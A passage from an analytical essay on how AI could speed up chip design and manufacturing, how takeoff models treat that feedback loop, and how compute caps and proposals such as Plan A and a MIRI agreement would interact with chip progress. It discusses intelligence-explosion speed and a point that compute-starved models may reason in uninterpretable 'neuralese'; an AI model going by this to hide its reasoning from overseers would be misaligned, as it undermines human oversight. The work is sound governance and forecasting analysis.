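Suppose AI doubled the speed of design progress, so that design improved chips 1.21-fold a year instead of 1.1-fold. After five years, chips would be 1.6 times as good as they would have been otherwise. If AI instead doubled the speed at which density improves, they would be three times as good. So if Dean's split holds in future, automating process research (developing new manufacturing methods) would move the baseline about twice as far on a logarithmic scale as automating design.

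Automated design could improve AI chips by making specialisation affordable. Designing a chip is expensive, so companies build chips that suit many kinds of AI model and sell them in large numbers. If design became cheap, they could build chips for a single type of model, and some start-ups already put particular model architectures directly into silicon. The gain from specialisation can be large, as it was with tensor cores. But a specialised chip loses much of its value if developers change the architecture.

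*Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) describes a limit to the gains from specialising chips. Designers specialise a chip by finding better uses for a fixed number of transistors, and each further improvement is harder to find. If transistor counts stop growing, the gains from specialisation shrink too, and designers hit what engineers call an accelerator wall. AI could then speed up design for a few years, but lasting progress would still need denser chips or a different way of computing.

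### What AI has done in chip design

The best-known result comes from Google, where Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained an AI system, later named AlphaChip, to place the large blocks of a chip (*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, 2021). The system places one block at a time, then receives a score for the finished layout based on estimated wire length and crowding. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well. The team reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who can take months.

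Other researchers dispute how good the method is. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt it for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that it generally did worse than both commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

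Goldie, Mirhoseini and a Google colleague replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 comparison had skipped pre-training, the stage in which the system practises on earlier chips. They also objected that the comparison had used far less compute, stopped training too early and tested the method on outdated chip technology. Pre-training is central to the disagreement because Google claims that the system improves with experience. Outsiders can't fully test that claim because the chips Google trained it on are secret.

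Google says it used AlphaChip to lay out 25 blocks of its Trillium chip, and that the wires in them were 6.2 per cent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Google has used the system for three generations of its AI chips, which suggests that the company finds it useful but doesn't show whether other software would have done as well. Shorter wires save some power and time, but a 6 per cent reduction in some blocks speeds up the whole chip by much less than 6 per cent.

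In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, had removed unnecessary bits from a matrix multiplication circuit in a forthcoming Google chip. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But DeepMind acknowledged in its paper that standard design software had independently found the same simplification at a later stage, so the finished chip would have been about as good without AlphaEvolve.

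In 2022 Nvidia reported that an AI system called PrefixRL had designed an adder, a circuit that adds two numbers, that was 25 per cent smaller than one designed by the best conventional software and just as fast. The architecture behind Nvidia's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Nvidia didn't say how much faster or smaller these circuits made the whole chip.

Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had used its AI tool DSO.ai to help design 100 complete commercial chips. The company reported productivity gains of more than threefold and, in the best case, 25 per cent lower power consumption.

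In 2026 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described a larger saving in labour. Whenever Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of standard cells, the small building blocks of its circuits. That used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool called NVCell now does it overnight on a single chip, and its cells match or beat those designed by people in size, power and speed.

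### Engineer hours and better chips

NVCell saves about 80 person-months of work for each new process, but the chip doesn't come out ten months sooner. Engineers can work on other parts of the chip while they wait for the cell library, and they may have to wait for the factory anyway. The chip itself improves only to the extent that the new cells are smaller or faster than the old ones. Engineers could use the saved time to test more designs and make better chips, but none of these companies has measured how much that helps.

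Google's chief scientist expects AI to shorten the whole chip design cycle from about 18 months to a few weeks. Ricursive Intelligence, which AlphaChip's lead developers founded to automate chip design, has raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

If AI did cut the cycle from 18 months to one, each new chip could contain design ideas 17 months newer. At Dean's rate of 1.1-fold a year for design, this would make chips about 14 per cent better. The gain would come only once, when the cycle gets shorter. To raise the yearly rate after that, designers would have to use the shorter cycles to find good ideas faster.

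There are fewer results for manufacturing. Nvidia's cuLitho software speeds up the calculations behind photomasks, the stencils that factories use to print circuits on silicon. Nvidia said in 2023 that the software could cut the work on one mask from two weeks to one night. Most of this speedup comes from moving conventional calculations onto faster chips, so it is only weak evidence that AI can do research on manufacturing processes.

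### Delays that AI labour cannot easily remove

Once designers finish designing a chip, they send the plans to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes the masks and builds up the chip layer by layer, which takes months because each layer has to be in place before the next is added. Other companies then supply the memory, and workers package and test the first chips. If a test reveals a serious fault, the designers may have to correct the plans and repeat much of the process. AI can't make the metal layers form faster, but it could find more faults before tape-out and so avoid some repeats.

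| Step | Approximate time | What more AI labour could do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | 18 months | Shorten most of the work |
| Making and testing the first chips | half a year or more | Reduce the number of repeats |
| Moving from one major manufacturing process to the next | 2 to 3 years | Choose better experiments |
| Taking a new transistor from laboratory to factory | 10 years | Choose better experiments |
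| Building a chip factory | 4 to 5 years | Improve plans and schedules |
| Building a gigawatt data centre | 2 years | Improve plans and schedules |

The figure for new transistors comes from *Intelligent Computing* (2022), and the one for gigawatt data centres from Epoch AI's dashboard. The steps partly overlap, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the rows. For example, TSMC develops several processes at once, and designers start work on a chip before its process is ready, but a faster designer still has to wait for the slowest step.

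Process engineers learn by running test wafers, the discs of silicon that factories cut into chips, and each batch can take weeks or months. AI could suggest better experiments and learn more from each result. It could also replace some experiments with simulations, although these are least reliable for materials and structures that nobody has built before. If more AI researchers shared the same laboratories, they would soon be waiting for wafers, much as AI research is held up when there are too few chips to run experiments.

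New chipmaking processes often need new machines as well. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and its suppliers have to expand before it can deliver many more. Memory can also limit production. Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip supply in late 2025, and a better processor design would not have relieved that shortage.

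Developers keep using old chips after better ones go on sale. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Better chips therefore raise a developer's total compute gradually. If AI starts speeding up chip research only a year or two before a milestone, most of the effect may come too late to change the milestone's date.

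### Diminishing returns to chip research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines the research behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing chip companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Maintaining the same rate of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving roughly every decade.

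The equation for software progress behind the sixfold estimate for a compute cut also works for chips if S stands for transistor density. Density grew by about 35 per cent a year on a logarithmic scale while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, so b is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore raises the effort needed to keep up the pace by about 15 per cent. Diminishing returns have been milder in chip research than in the worked example for software, where b is 1.7 and each doubling of efficiency more than triples the effort needed.

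Diminishing returns have probably become steeper since 2014. If research effort still grows by 7 per cent a year but density now grows only 1.25-fold a year, b is about 0.3. Effort has probably grown faster than that, given how much the industry has expanded, which would make b higher.

These numbers help answer the open question of whether chip progress would stop if AI chip sales stopped growing. If research effort stayed at its current level, the growth rate of density would take about 15 years to halve under the same equation, whether b is 0.2 or 0.3. Over a delay of a few years, a freeze in research budgets would therefore slow chip progress only slightly. A cut would slow it more, because halving research effort immediately halves the growth rate. For gains to soon fall to near zero, as suggested on LessWrong, chip companies would have to abandon most of their research.

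The speedup from extra research effort also shrinks over time. If AI doubled research effort and effort then kept growing at 7 per cent a year, density would improve twice as fast as normal at first, about 1.5 times as fast after five years and 1.3 times as fast after ten. This calculation leaves out supply chain delays, so the real gain would start later.

Research effort depends on more than the number of researchers. The spending in Bloom and colleagues' data also paid for laboratories, test wafers and machines, which AI labour doesn't supply. If the elasticity of research effort to labour were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, four times as many researchers would double research effort, and ten times as many would raise it about threefold.

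## What happens to the delay when AI itself speeds up chip progress?

AI can add to the number of chip researchers only if developers have the compute to run it, and part of that compute comes from better chips. Chip progress is therefore part of a loop:

1. More compute and better software give developers more capable AI and let them run more copies of it.
2. Some of those copies work on chips, alongside the human engineers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.
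3. Factories adopt the new designs and manufacturing methods and start making better chips.
4. Developers buy those chips, which gives them more compute, and the loop starts again.

In this loop, a compute limit leaves fewer copies of AI to work on chips, and it may stop developers from gaining compute when better chips arrive.

### How strong is the loop?

Economists usually describe research on a technology with an equation that *GATE* applies to chips:

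(dH/dt) / H = θ × I^λ / H^φ.

H is hardware efficiency, the amount of compute a dollar buys, and I is yearly investment in hardware research. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much faster chips improve when research investment rises, and φ plays the same role as b in the software equation behind the sixfold estimate.

The Full Takeoff Model uses a similar relationship. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, fitted it to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. This corresponds to a λ of 1 and a φ of 0.2 in the equation above. Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistor density also gave a φ of 0.2, though both estimates draw on the history of one industry.

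Suppose that AI does all the chip research and that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to H. The growth rate of H is then proportional to H^(λ−φ), so chip progress accelerates if λ is larger than φ. If φ is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, a tenfold improvement in chips doubles the rate of further progress. If λ is instead 0.1, the same improvement slows further progress by about a fifth.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives what it calls very rough odds of about 65 per cent that chip research would accelerate on its own once AI had automated it. Forethought starts from five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of research. It expects that return to fall, because AI supplies only the thinking and chips are getting closer to physical limits, but to stay above one doubling.

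*GATE* models the slowdown near physical limits by multiplying the growth rate by the fraction of possible orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress that remains. Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about two OOMs within the current paradigm and about six if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary, irreversible computation requires. In *GATE*'s equation, a tenfold improvement would halve the rate of chip progress if two OOMs were left, but reduce it by only a sixth if six were left.

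### What drives chip research in the models?

In the Full Takeoff Model, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4 per cent a year until the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential, which happens when AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. After that they grow by about 17 per cent a year. AI also takes over a growing share of research tasks, which multiplies the effect of the added people and equipment. If investment and automation each double research input, the total is four times as large.

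Equipment limits how much AI labour can achieve. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

*GATE* measures research input as total investment in dollars, so it doesn't separate AI labour from human labour. That investment rises as AI raises output and makes compute more valuable. In the model, a hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of consumption over time. Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, considers it better than earlier ones at representing how AI earnings pay for more chip factories.

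Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves its own algorithms and data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories. Only the chip-technology loop counts as chip progress, because the production loop adds chips of the same quality.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research before chip research. AI companies can collect data on their own staff's work, but much of what chip researchers know passes from person to person inside other companies. Testing a chip idea also requires physical experiments.

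### How long does the loop take?

Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months. Bringing a new chip technology into factories takes months, and producing a stock of the new chips takes many more. Building new factories takes years. Design changes that don't require refitting factories can be used sooner.

The Full Takeoff Model includes a delay between hardware research and new leading chips, but none between developing an AI system and deploying it. Chip progress in the model depends on cumulative research spending, so it also responds slowly to growth in human research budgets. If annual spending growth rises from 5 to 17 per cent, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10 per cent a year. AI labour can have a faster effect because it can multiply the research done in a single year.

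*GATE*'s research equation has no waiting time. The delay comes afterwards, because better chips help only once someone buys them:

dQ/dt = (spending on new chips × H) − δ × Q.

Installed chips wear out or become obsolete at a rate of about 30 per cent a year. Suppose spending on new chips is constant and AI raises chip progress from 1.35-fold to 1.82-fold a year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. After one year, the total computing power of all installed chips is growing only 1.57-fold a year, and after two years 1.70-fold. This slow start leaves total compute about eight months behind where it would have been if its growth had jumped to 1.82-fold immediately.

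Buying chips faster is an expensive way to shorten this wait. In *GATE*, the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with its speed.

### How far does the loop move the unrestricted date?

A slide deck on Davidson's framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, splits growth in effective training compute into three parts. The table below compares the last decade with the period in which the share of tasks AI can automate rises from 20 to 100 per cent.

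| Source of growth | Last decade (OOMs a year) | From 20 to 100 per cent of tasks (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The deck's median for the distance between the two milestones is 3.5 OOMs, which takes 2.7 years at 1.3 OOMs a year. If compute kept getting cheaper at the old rate of 0.1 OOMs a year, the total rate would be 1.2 and the period would last 2.9 years. So AI's help with chips brings the second milestone forward by just under three months. On these numbers, measuring a delay against a trend baseline gives nearly the same result as measuring it against an endogenous-chip baseline.

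AI speeding up chip progress makes more difference if overall progress is slow. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the longer write-up of the same framework, gives an example with a distance of six orders of magnitude and continuous growth rates of 30 per cent for spending, 40 per cent for FLOP per dollar and 40 per cent for software. Covering that distance would take 12.6 years, or 9.2 years if AI doubled the growth rate of FLOP per dollar and changed nothing else.

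The averages in the slide deck also don't show when the speedup happens. Davidson reports median doubling times from 10,000 simulations, and the table below converts these times into yearly growth.

| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.25× a year | 1.27× a year |
| 5 years | 1.29× a year | 1.33× a year |
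| 2 years | 1.8× a year | 1.8× a year |
| 1 year | 10× a year | 32× a year |

Chip progress is barely faster five years before full automation than it is ten years before. A baseline in which AI speeds up chip progress is therefore much like one in which chips improve on trend, until the last few years before full automation. The final figure is hard to believe, because AI would have to shorten nearly every step of chip design and manufacturing at once.

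Davidson also compares the model with Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast in which FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years regardless of AI progress. AI's contribution to its own development moves full automation about six years earlier. Faster chip progress accounts for only part of that shift, which also includes the effects of faster software progress and economic growth.

### Where would a compute limit enter?

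None of these forecasts accounts for restrictions on AI. Davidson doesn't include an unusually large effort to slow AI down, and Forethought excludes regulation from its estimate of the odds of acceleration. However, a modeller can see from the equations where a limit could be added.

In the Full Takeoff Model, the compute in the largest training run depends on world spending on compute, FLOP per dollar and the share of the world's compute used for that run. A cap on training runs would limit that share. Developers could still use the rest of their compute to run existing AI on chip research, but that AI would improve more slowly. A cap on total spending would limit both training and the number of AI copies that could work on chip research. Either cap could also delay the point when people take AI seriously enough to spend more on hardware research.

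*GATE* already has a ceiling on usable compute, which represents the heat that the Earth can safely absorb:

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q / C),

where C is the ceiling, 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. A modeller could represent a cap on operations by lowering C. The cap would be a soft one, because developers with installed compute equal to C could use only half of it, and they would need nine times C to use 90 per cent of the permitted amount. A modeller could represent a cap in dollars by restricting spending on new chips. A cap on chip area would require a new variable, since *GATE* measures hardware only by what a dollar buys.

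In Forethought's framework, a ban on new factories would stop the chip production loop but not the chip research loop. A cap on operations would stop both, leaving only the software loop. Forethought estimates about a 90 per cent chance that progress eventually accelerates with all three loops, and about 50 per cent with software alone. A cap on operations could therefore prevent acceleration in some scenarios where a cap on area would only delay it.

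### What would a limit do to chip progress?

Cutting compute tenfold leaves about a tenth as many AIs to do chip research, but research usually slows less than tenfold. The Full Takeoff Model combines tasks with a CES production function, in which abundant work on one task can only partly make up for scarce work on another. The model has separate CES functions for hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

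Suppose that AI has taken over half the tasks in chip research, so people can do twice as much work on each of the others. If AI does A times as much work on each of its tasks as people used to, Davidson's best guess about the strength of bottlenecks gives

research input = (0.5 × A^(−0.5) + 0.5 × 2^(−0.5))^(−2).

Research input is 1 without AI and 6.6 when AI labour (A) is 200. A tenfold cut in AI labour from that level reduces research input to 4.6, which removes about a third of AI's boost. If A starts at 20, the same cut reduces research input from 4.6 to 2 and removes almost three quarters of the boost. These figures leave out tasks that need equipment, and including those tasks would make the loss of AI labour matter less.

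Compute limits can reduce chip sales by more than they reduce compute, which leaves less money for research. Suppose the stock of AI chips grows 1.65-fold a year, Dean's rate for production, and 30 per cent of chips need replacing each year. Buyers then need new chips equal to 95 per cent of the existing stock each year. After a worldwide freeze they need only 30 per cent, so sales fall by about two thirds. If governments also cut the stock to a tenth, sales fall by 97 per cent. In either case, chip companies would lose most of the income that pays for research on AI chips.

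In Davidson's fitted relationship, halving research spending would slow chip progress from 1.35-fold to 1.16-fold a year.

As factories make more chips, they learn to reduce the share that are faulty. If they made fewer chips, they would learn more slowly, and each working chip would cost more. Slower learning would affect cost more than performance per area, so it matters most under a cap set in dollars.

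A cap on chip area would encourage research on density and design, because buyers who can't get more silicon will pay more for chips that do more with each square millimetre. A cap on power would likewise encourage research on energy efficiency. A cap on operations would remove most of the incentive to make faster chips, though buyers would still want cheaper ones.

| Effect of a limit | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* |
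|---|---|---|
| Less AI labour | Yes | Only as part of total research investment |
| Less money for research | Only through slower economic growth and a later "wake up" | Yes, through lower output and lower returns |
| Less learning in production | No separate term | No separate term |
| Higher reward for efficient chips | No, spending follows a preset rule | Yes, if the limit is in dollars |

Forethought gives estimates instead of a simulation, and they cover only one of these four effects, AI labour. Davidson acknowledges that the Full Takeoff Model leaves out incentives to invest. His fit also relates FLOP per dollar directly to research spending, so any past gains from learning in production count as returns to research.

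### Example: a tenfold cut in chip area

In an illustrative example, a government cuts the total area of AI chips in use to a tenth and holds it there, but lets owners replace old chips with better ones. Without AI's help, performance per area grows 1.35-fold a year, and better chips restore the lost compute in 7.7 years. If AI fits two years of chip progress into one, performance per area grows 1.82-fold a year, and restoring the lost compute takes 3.8 years.

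But the cut also leaves less AI to work on chips. If the cut removes half of AI's boost, performance per area grows 1.57-fold a year and recovery takes 5.1 years. Half is a guess, though it lies between the two results from the CES formula.

Suppose a second world also holds its chip area constant, but at the original level, and gets the full boost. It starts with 100 units of compute, while the restricted world starts with 10. After five years, better chips have brought the restricted world to 95 units, almost its level before the cut. The other world has about 2,000, so the gap has grown from tenfold to 21-fold.

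Both results are correct because the 5.1-year recovery time compares the restricted world with its own past, while the 21-fold gap compares it with an unrestricted world on the same date, where chips have been improving faster all along. The catch-up rule doesn't limit the delay here, because the cut has lowered the growth rate of compute. The restricted world is 5.1 years behind when it regains its old level, and it falls another three months behind each year after that.

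The table below also applies these rates to the toy model, in which a milestone requires four OOMs of effective compute and software adds 0.5 OOM a year.

| Effect of AI on chip progress | Chip progress after the cut | Years to regain old compute | Gap after five years | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boost in either world | 1.35× a year | 7.7 | 10× | 1.6 years |
| Boost, and the cut removes none of it | 1.82× a year | 3.8 | 10× | 1.3 years |
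| Boost, and the cut removes half of it | 1.57× a year | 5.1 | 21× | 1.9 years |
| Boost, and the cut removes all of it | 1.35× a year | 7.7 | 45× | 2.7 years |

AI's help with chips can therefore shorten or lengthen the delay from a compute cut. If the restricted world keeps the whole boost, faster chip progress makes up for the cut sooner, and the delay falls from 1.6 to 1.3 years. If the cut removes more than about a quarter of the boost, the delay is longer than it would be without any boost.

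An easy mistake is to include AI's boost in only one of the two worlds. An analyst who let AI speed up chips at half strength after the cut, but used the ordinary 1.35-fold trend as the baseline, would find that the gap shrank to 4.7-fold in five years. They would report a delay of 0.8 years instead of 1.9.

### Is the loop too slow to matter?

Forethought points out that even if AI automated chip and software research at the same time, software could drive the vast majority of progress because each round of improvement is shorter. If training takes three months and new chips take a year, AI can complete about four rounds of software improvement before the first better chips arrive. Davidson expects that once AI matches humans at all cognitive tasks, software efficiency will first double in a month or less, and superintelligence will follow within a year. Most chips that this AI designed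 would then arrive too late to affect the date of superintelligence.

Davidson expects AI to automate a significant fraction of hardware research years before it can do every cognitive task, so better chips could already be on their way when software progress takes off. He accepts that long delays in putting AI to work could prevent this. AI has brought only small improvements to chip design so far, so a large early effect is uncertain.

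A compute limit also gives the feedback loop between AI and chip progress more time to contribute. Suppose the final period of rapid progress would take one year on today's hardware, and no better chips arrive in the first year. Without a limit, the period ends before the loop can contribute. With a tenfold cut in compute and chips that don't improve, it lasts about six years. But if the limit applies to chip area and chips improve 1.57-fold a year from the second year on, the restricted developer's compute gradually recovers. Applying the formula behind the sixfold estimate to the remaining shortfall at each moment gives a period of about 3.9 years.

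In this rough calculation, AI's speedup of chip progress doesn't change the unrestricted date, but it shortens the delay from five years to 2.9. The true delay would be somewhat longer because owners would replace their chips gradually. Under a cap on operations, better chips couldn't help, so the delay would stay at five years. The AI Futures Project leaves automated hardware research out of its model, which may therefore matter less for an unrestricted forecast than for one with a limit that allows better chips.

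If software progress were fast enough, AI would still improve chips too slowly to shorten the delay. For example, if the final period would take two months without a compute limit and the limit slowed it sixfold, it would take a year, and the better chips would arrive just as it ended.

Software may also improve rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slow, a scenario Forethought finds fairly plausible. Later progress would then depend on chip technology or on all three loops. In another scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress, which speeds up only once AI and robots can expand chip production. In both scenarios, better chips would have years to make a difference, even without a compute limit.

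## What do policy proposals assume about chip progress?

Chips that keep improving under a limit can undo part of it, so how long a policy delays AI depends on what it allows to grow. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, lets compute grow and holds software back. Other proposals stop compute from growing, or restrict only the share that companies use for research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a minimum standard for judging other ideas. To meet that standard, a politician who proposes a data-centre ban, for example, would need an equally good account of where the ban leads.

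### Plan A lets compute grow

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes the plan's stages. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models, though companies can keep running existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. The consortium keeps AI at or below the level of top human experts until 2039, while researchers work out how to make AI reliably do what people intend. It then relaxes the limit, and ASI follows in 2040 instead of 2030.

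Software progress slows under the plan but doesn't stop. The plan requires companies to publish their research, so they gain less from discovering a better algorithm. In an online discussion of the plan, a member of the AI Futures Project calls this weaker incentive an advantage, but expects some algorithmic progress anyway because alignment research produces it as a side effect. Dean, who helped write the plan, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

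*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement to the plan in which compute grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033. From 2034 to 2040, it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (1.3-fold to twofold) a year.

Better chips can supply only a small part of the early growth. If performance per area keeps growing 1.35-fold a year, the total area of AI chips has to grow 3.7-fold a year. Dean's forecast for the years to 2027 has it growing 1.65-fold a year. Even if AI doubled the speed of chip progress, chip area would have to grow 2.75-fold a year. A chip factory takes four to five years to build, so companies would have to start most of the factories needed well before the agreement, unless AI and robots could build them much faster.

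After 2033, by contrast, better chips could account for nearly all the growth that the plan allows, since chip progress of 1.35-fold a year is 0.13 orders of magnitude, or 0.26 at double speed. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments would auction permits to limit how fast people add compute and robots. If those permits were measured in chips or silicon instead of operations, the speed of chip progress would largely determine how much compute they allowed.

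### How much of the overhang comes from better chips?

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, uses the plan's own growth rates to argue that a breakdown of the plan would be dangerous. Under its rule that each tenfold increase in compute gives a fivefold speedup, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

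The 2040 figure uses the middle of the plan's range for later growth. At the ends of that range, the explosion would be about 240 or 1,600 times faster, rather than 600. The table below applies the same fivefold rule to slower paths to separate the effect of chip progress from that of building more chips.

| What grows from 2030 | Compute by 2033 | Speedup by 2033 | Compute by 2040 | Speedup by 2040 |
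|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips only (1.35× a year) | 2.5× | 1.9× | 20× | 8× |
| Better chips only, at double speed (1.82× a year) | 6× | 3.5× | 400× | 66× |
| Dean's trend for the world's stock (2.25× a year) | 11× | 5.5× | 3,300× | 290× |
| Plan A | about 100× | 25× | about 10,000× | about 600× |

Most of the danger in 2033 comes from the extraordinary building programme. If the stock of compute grew only at Dean's rate, a breakdown that year would produce an explosion about five times faster, rather than 25 times. By 2040, however, the speedup would be eightfold even if the world had only replaced old chips and added no chip area. A pause that permits replacement therefore also accumulates an overhang, but more slowly.

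The fivefold rule is also uncertain. A tenfold cut in compute caused a slowdown by a factor of 2.2 to 10, depending on which of the assumptions about research compared earlier was used. If the same factors hold for increases, a hundredfold increase in compute would speed up an explosion by a factor of 5 to 100.

An overhang changes the speed of the final stage much more than its date. Suppose an explosion would start in January 2030 and take a year, and the deal postpones its start to January 2033. On 2030 hardware, ASI would then arrive in January 2034, three years later than without the deal. If the explosion runs 25 times faster, ASI arrives in mid-January 2033, still two years later than without the deal. The overhang can't shorten the delay by more than the length of the original explosion. But measuring the deal only by years of delay misses that governments would have two weeks to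 react instead of a year.

The critique also describes a second overhang, in software. Companies publish new algorithms, and the consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned ones almost at once. More countries and companies would also own enough compute to use them, so each would have more reason to fear that another was about to do so.

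How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Someone who thinks a normal intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one, but someone who expects a compute shortage to prevent any explosion in 2030 has a lot to lose, because the extra chips could make one possible. The dispute over whether labour can replace experiments therefore affects how risky Plan A looks. If labour cannot replace near-frontier experiments, a freeze on compute slows AI progress considerably, and a hundredfold increase in compute removes that limit.

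The plan's main safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country can destroy the other's data centres in response to cheating. According to the critique, leaders would probably not carry out this threat, because they would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. A member of the AI Futures Project put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens before 2040 at about 50 per cent. In August 2026 the project also acknowledged that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends.

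### Why scale hardware at all?

Forethought's alternative is to ban building new compute and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Since compute wouldn't accumulate, the pause would be more stable and any breakdown would be less explosive.

The case for doing the reverse is that capability gained from hardware is probably safer than capability gained from software. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in ordinary text, which people can read. Developers with little compute have to get the same capability from smaller, more efficient models, which may reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't interpret. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* accepts that this is a big advantage, but argues that someone will have to learn to align neuralese models eventually, and that AI which is easier to align could help with that under either plan.

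Software also leaks to covert projects, which can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Improving software therefore helps cheats more than adding hardware does. The critique suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing hardware and software together so that the best software runs badly on other chips. Neither measure would help if someone found an efficient algorithm that worked on ordinary hardware.

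The critique argues for starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse, but it leaves open which approach is safer. If software-based progress turned out to be dangerous, governments could build more data centres, though this would take time. To reverse dangerous hardware-based progress, they would have to persuade people to demolish data centres and factories worth enormous sums.

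A construction ban would not by itself stop chip research. If research continued at 1.35-fold a year through a ten-year ban, the first new chips afterwards would have about 20 times the performance per area of those installed before it. Developers couldn't use this progress immediately, because they would first have to build factories. The gain would probably be less than twentyfold, because chip companies would have few AI sales to pay for the research. But transistors might keep shrinking for phones, and if density alone improved at Dean's rate of 1.25-fold a year, the new chips would still have about nine times the performance per area.

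Hardware progress may also be easier for officials to control than algorithmic progress. One participant in the discussion with the AI Futures Project doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. Regulators would have to judge obscure papers from many countries, and the small gain from each paper would rarely justify a diplomatic crisis. Chips, factories and lithography machines are physical objects, which governments have more experience controlling.

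If that is right, Plan A depends heavily on its ceiling on capability. In the toy model's trend baseline, software and compute each add 0.5 OOMs a year to effective compute, for a total of 1 OOM. With software progress at half speed and compute growing by 0.7 OOMs a year, effective compute would still grow by 0.95 OOMs a year, almost as fast as the baseline. The consortium would have to stop companies from using most of their new compute to train more capable models.

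### The MIRI agreement and the chip supply chain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, monitoring of chips and restrictions on research. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards ASI. In the AI Futures Project's terms, the proposal is a Plan S, for shutdown, and participants in the discussion describe its aim as a delay of more than 25 years.

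The agreement's two main numbers are 16 H100s, the largest group it allows outside monitored sites, and 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform a training run of that size. Because the agreement counts H100-equivalents, the largest permitted group would still need about five years however much chips improved. If the agreement counted chips instead, and chips kept improving about 1.57-fold a year, then after five years 16 of the newest chips could perform the same training run in about six months.

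Software progress is the bigger threat to these limits. By Nesov's figure, the largest runs of 2024 used about 300 times as much compute as the cap allows. If software efficiency kept growing threefold a year, it would close that gap in just over five years. To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year, from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. A hidden group of sixteen H100s could do a run of that size in about a week, so the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well.

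Software would probably improve more slowly than that with so little compute for experiments, and many of the most valuable algorithms help only at a larger scale. Even so, over a 25-year delay, the restrictions on research matter at least as much as the caps, and they would need to prevent almost all software progress.

Chip progress would make an illegal cluster cheaper each year, though it wouldn't raise either ceiling. A ban on software research alone wouldn't keep illegal clusters from getting cheaper. Governments would also have to restrict research on AI chips, or control production so tightly that cheap chips never reached unmonitored buyers.

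*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect lets more people train a model of a given capability, and the performance effect lets each of them train a more capable one. Leading developers normally benefit too, so they stay ahead. A fixed ceiling removes the performance effect for everyone who obeys it, while the access effect continues for anyone who ignores it.

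Some participants in the same discussion would go further and have governments dismantle the supply chain. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and disperse the engineers who know how to use them. This would stop chip progress and reverse some of it. The participant who proposed the idea thinks that if the agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Under Plan A, by contrast, a breakdown leaves the world with far more compute than it had at the start.

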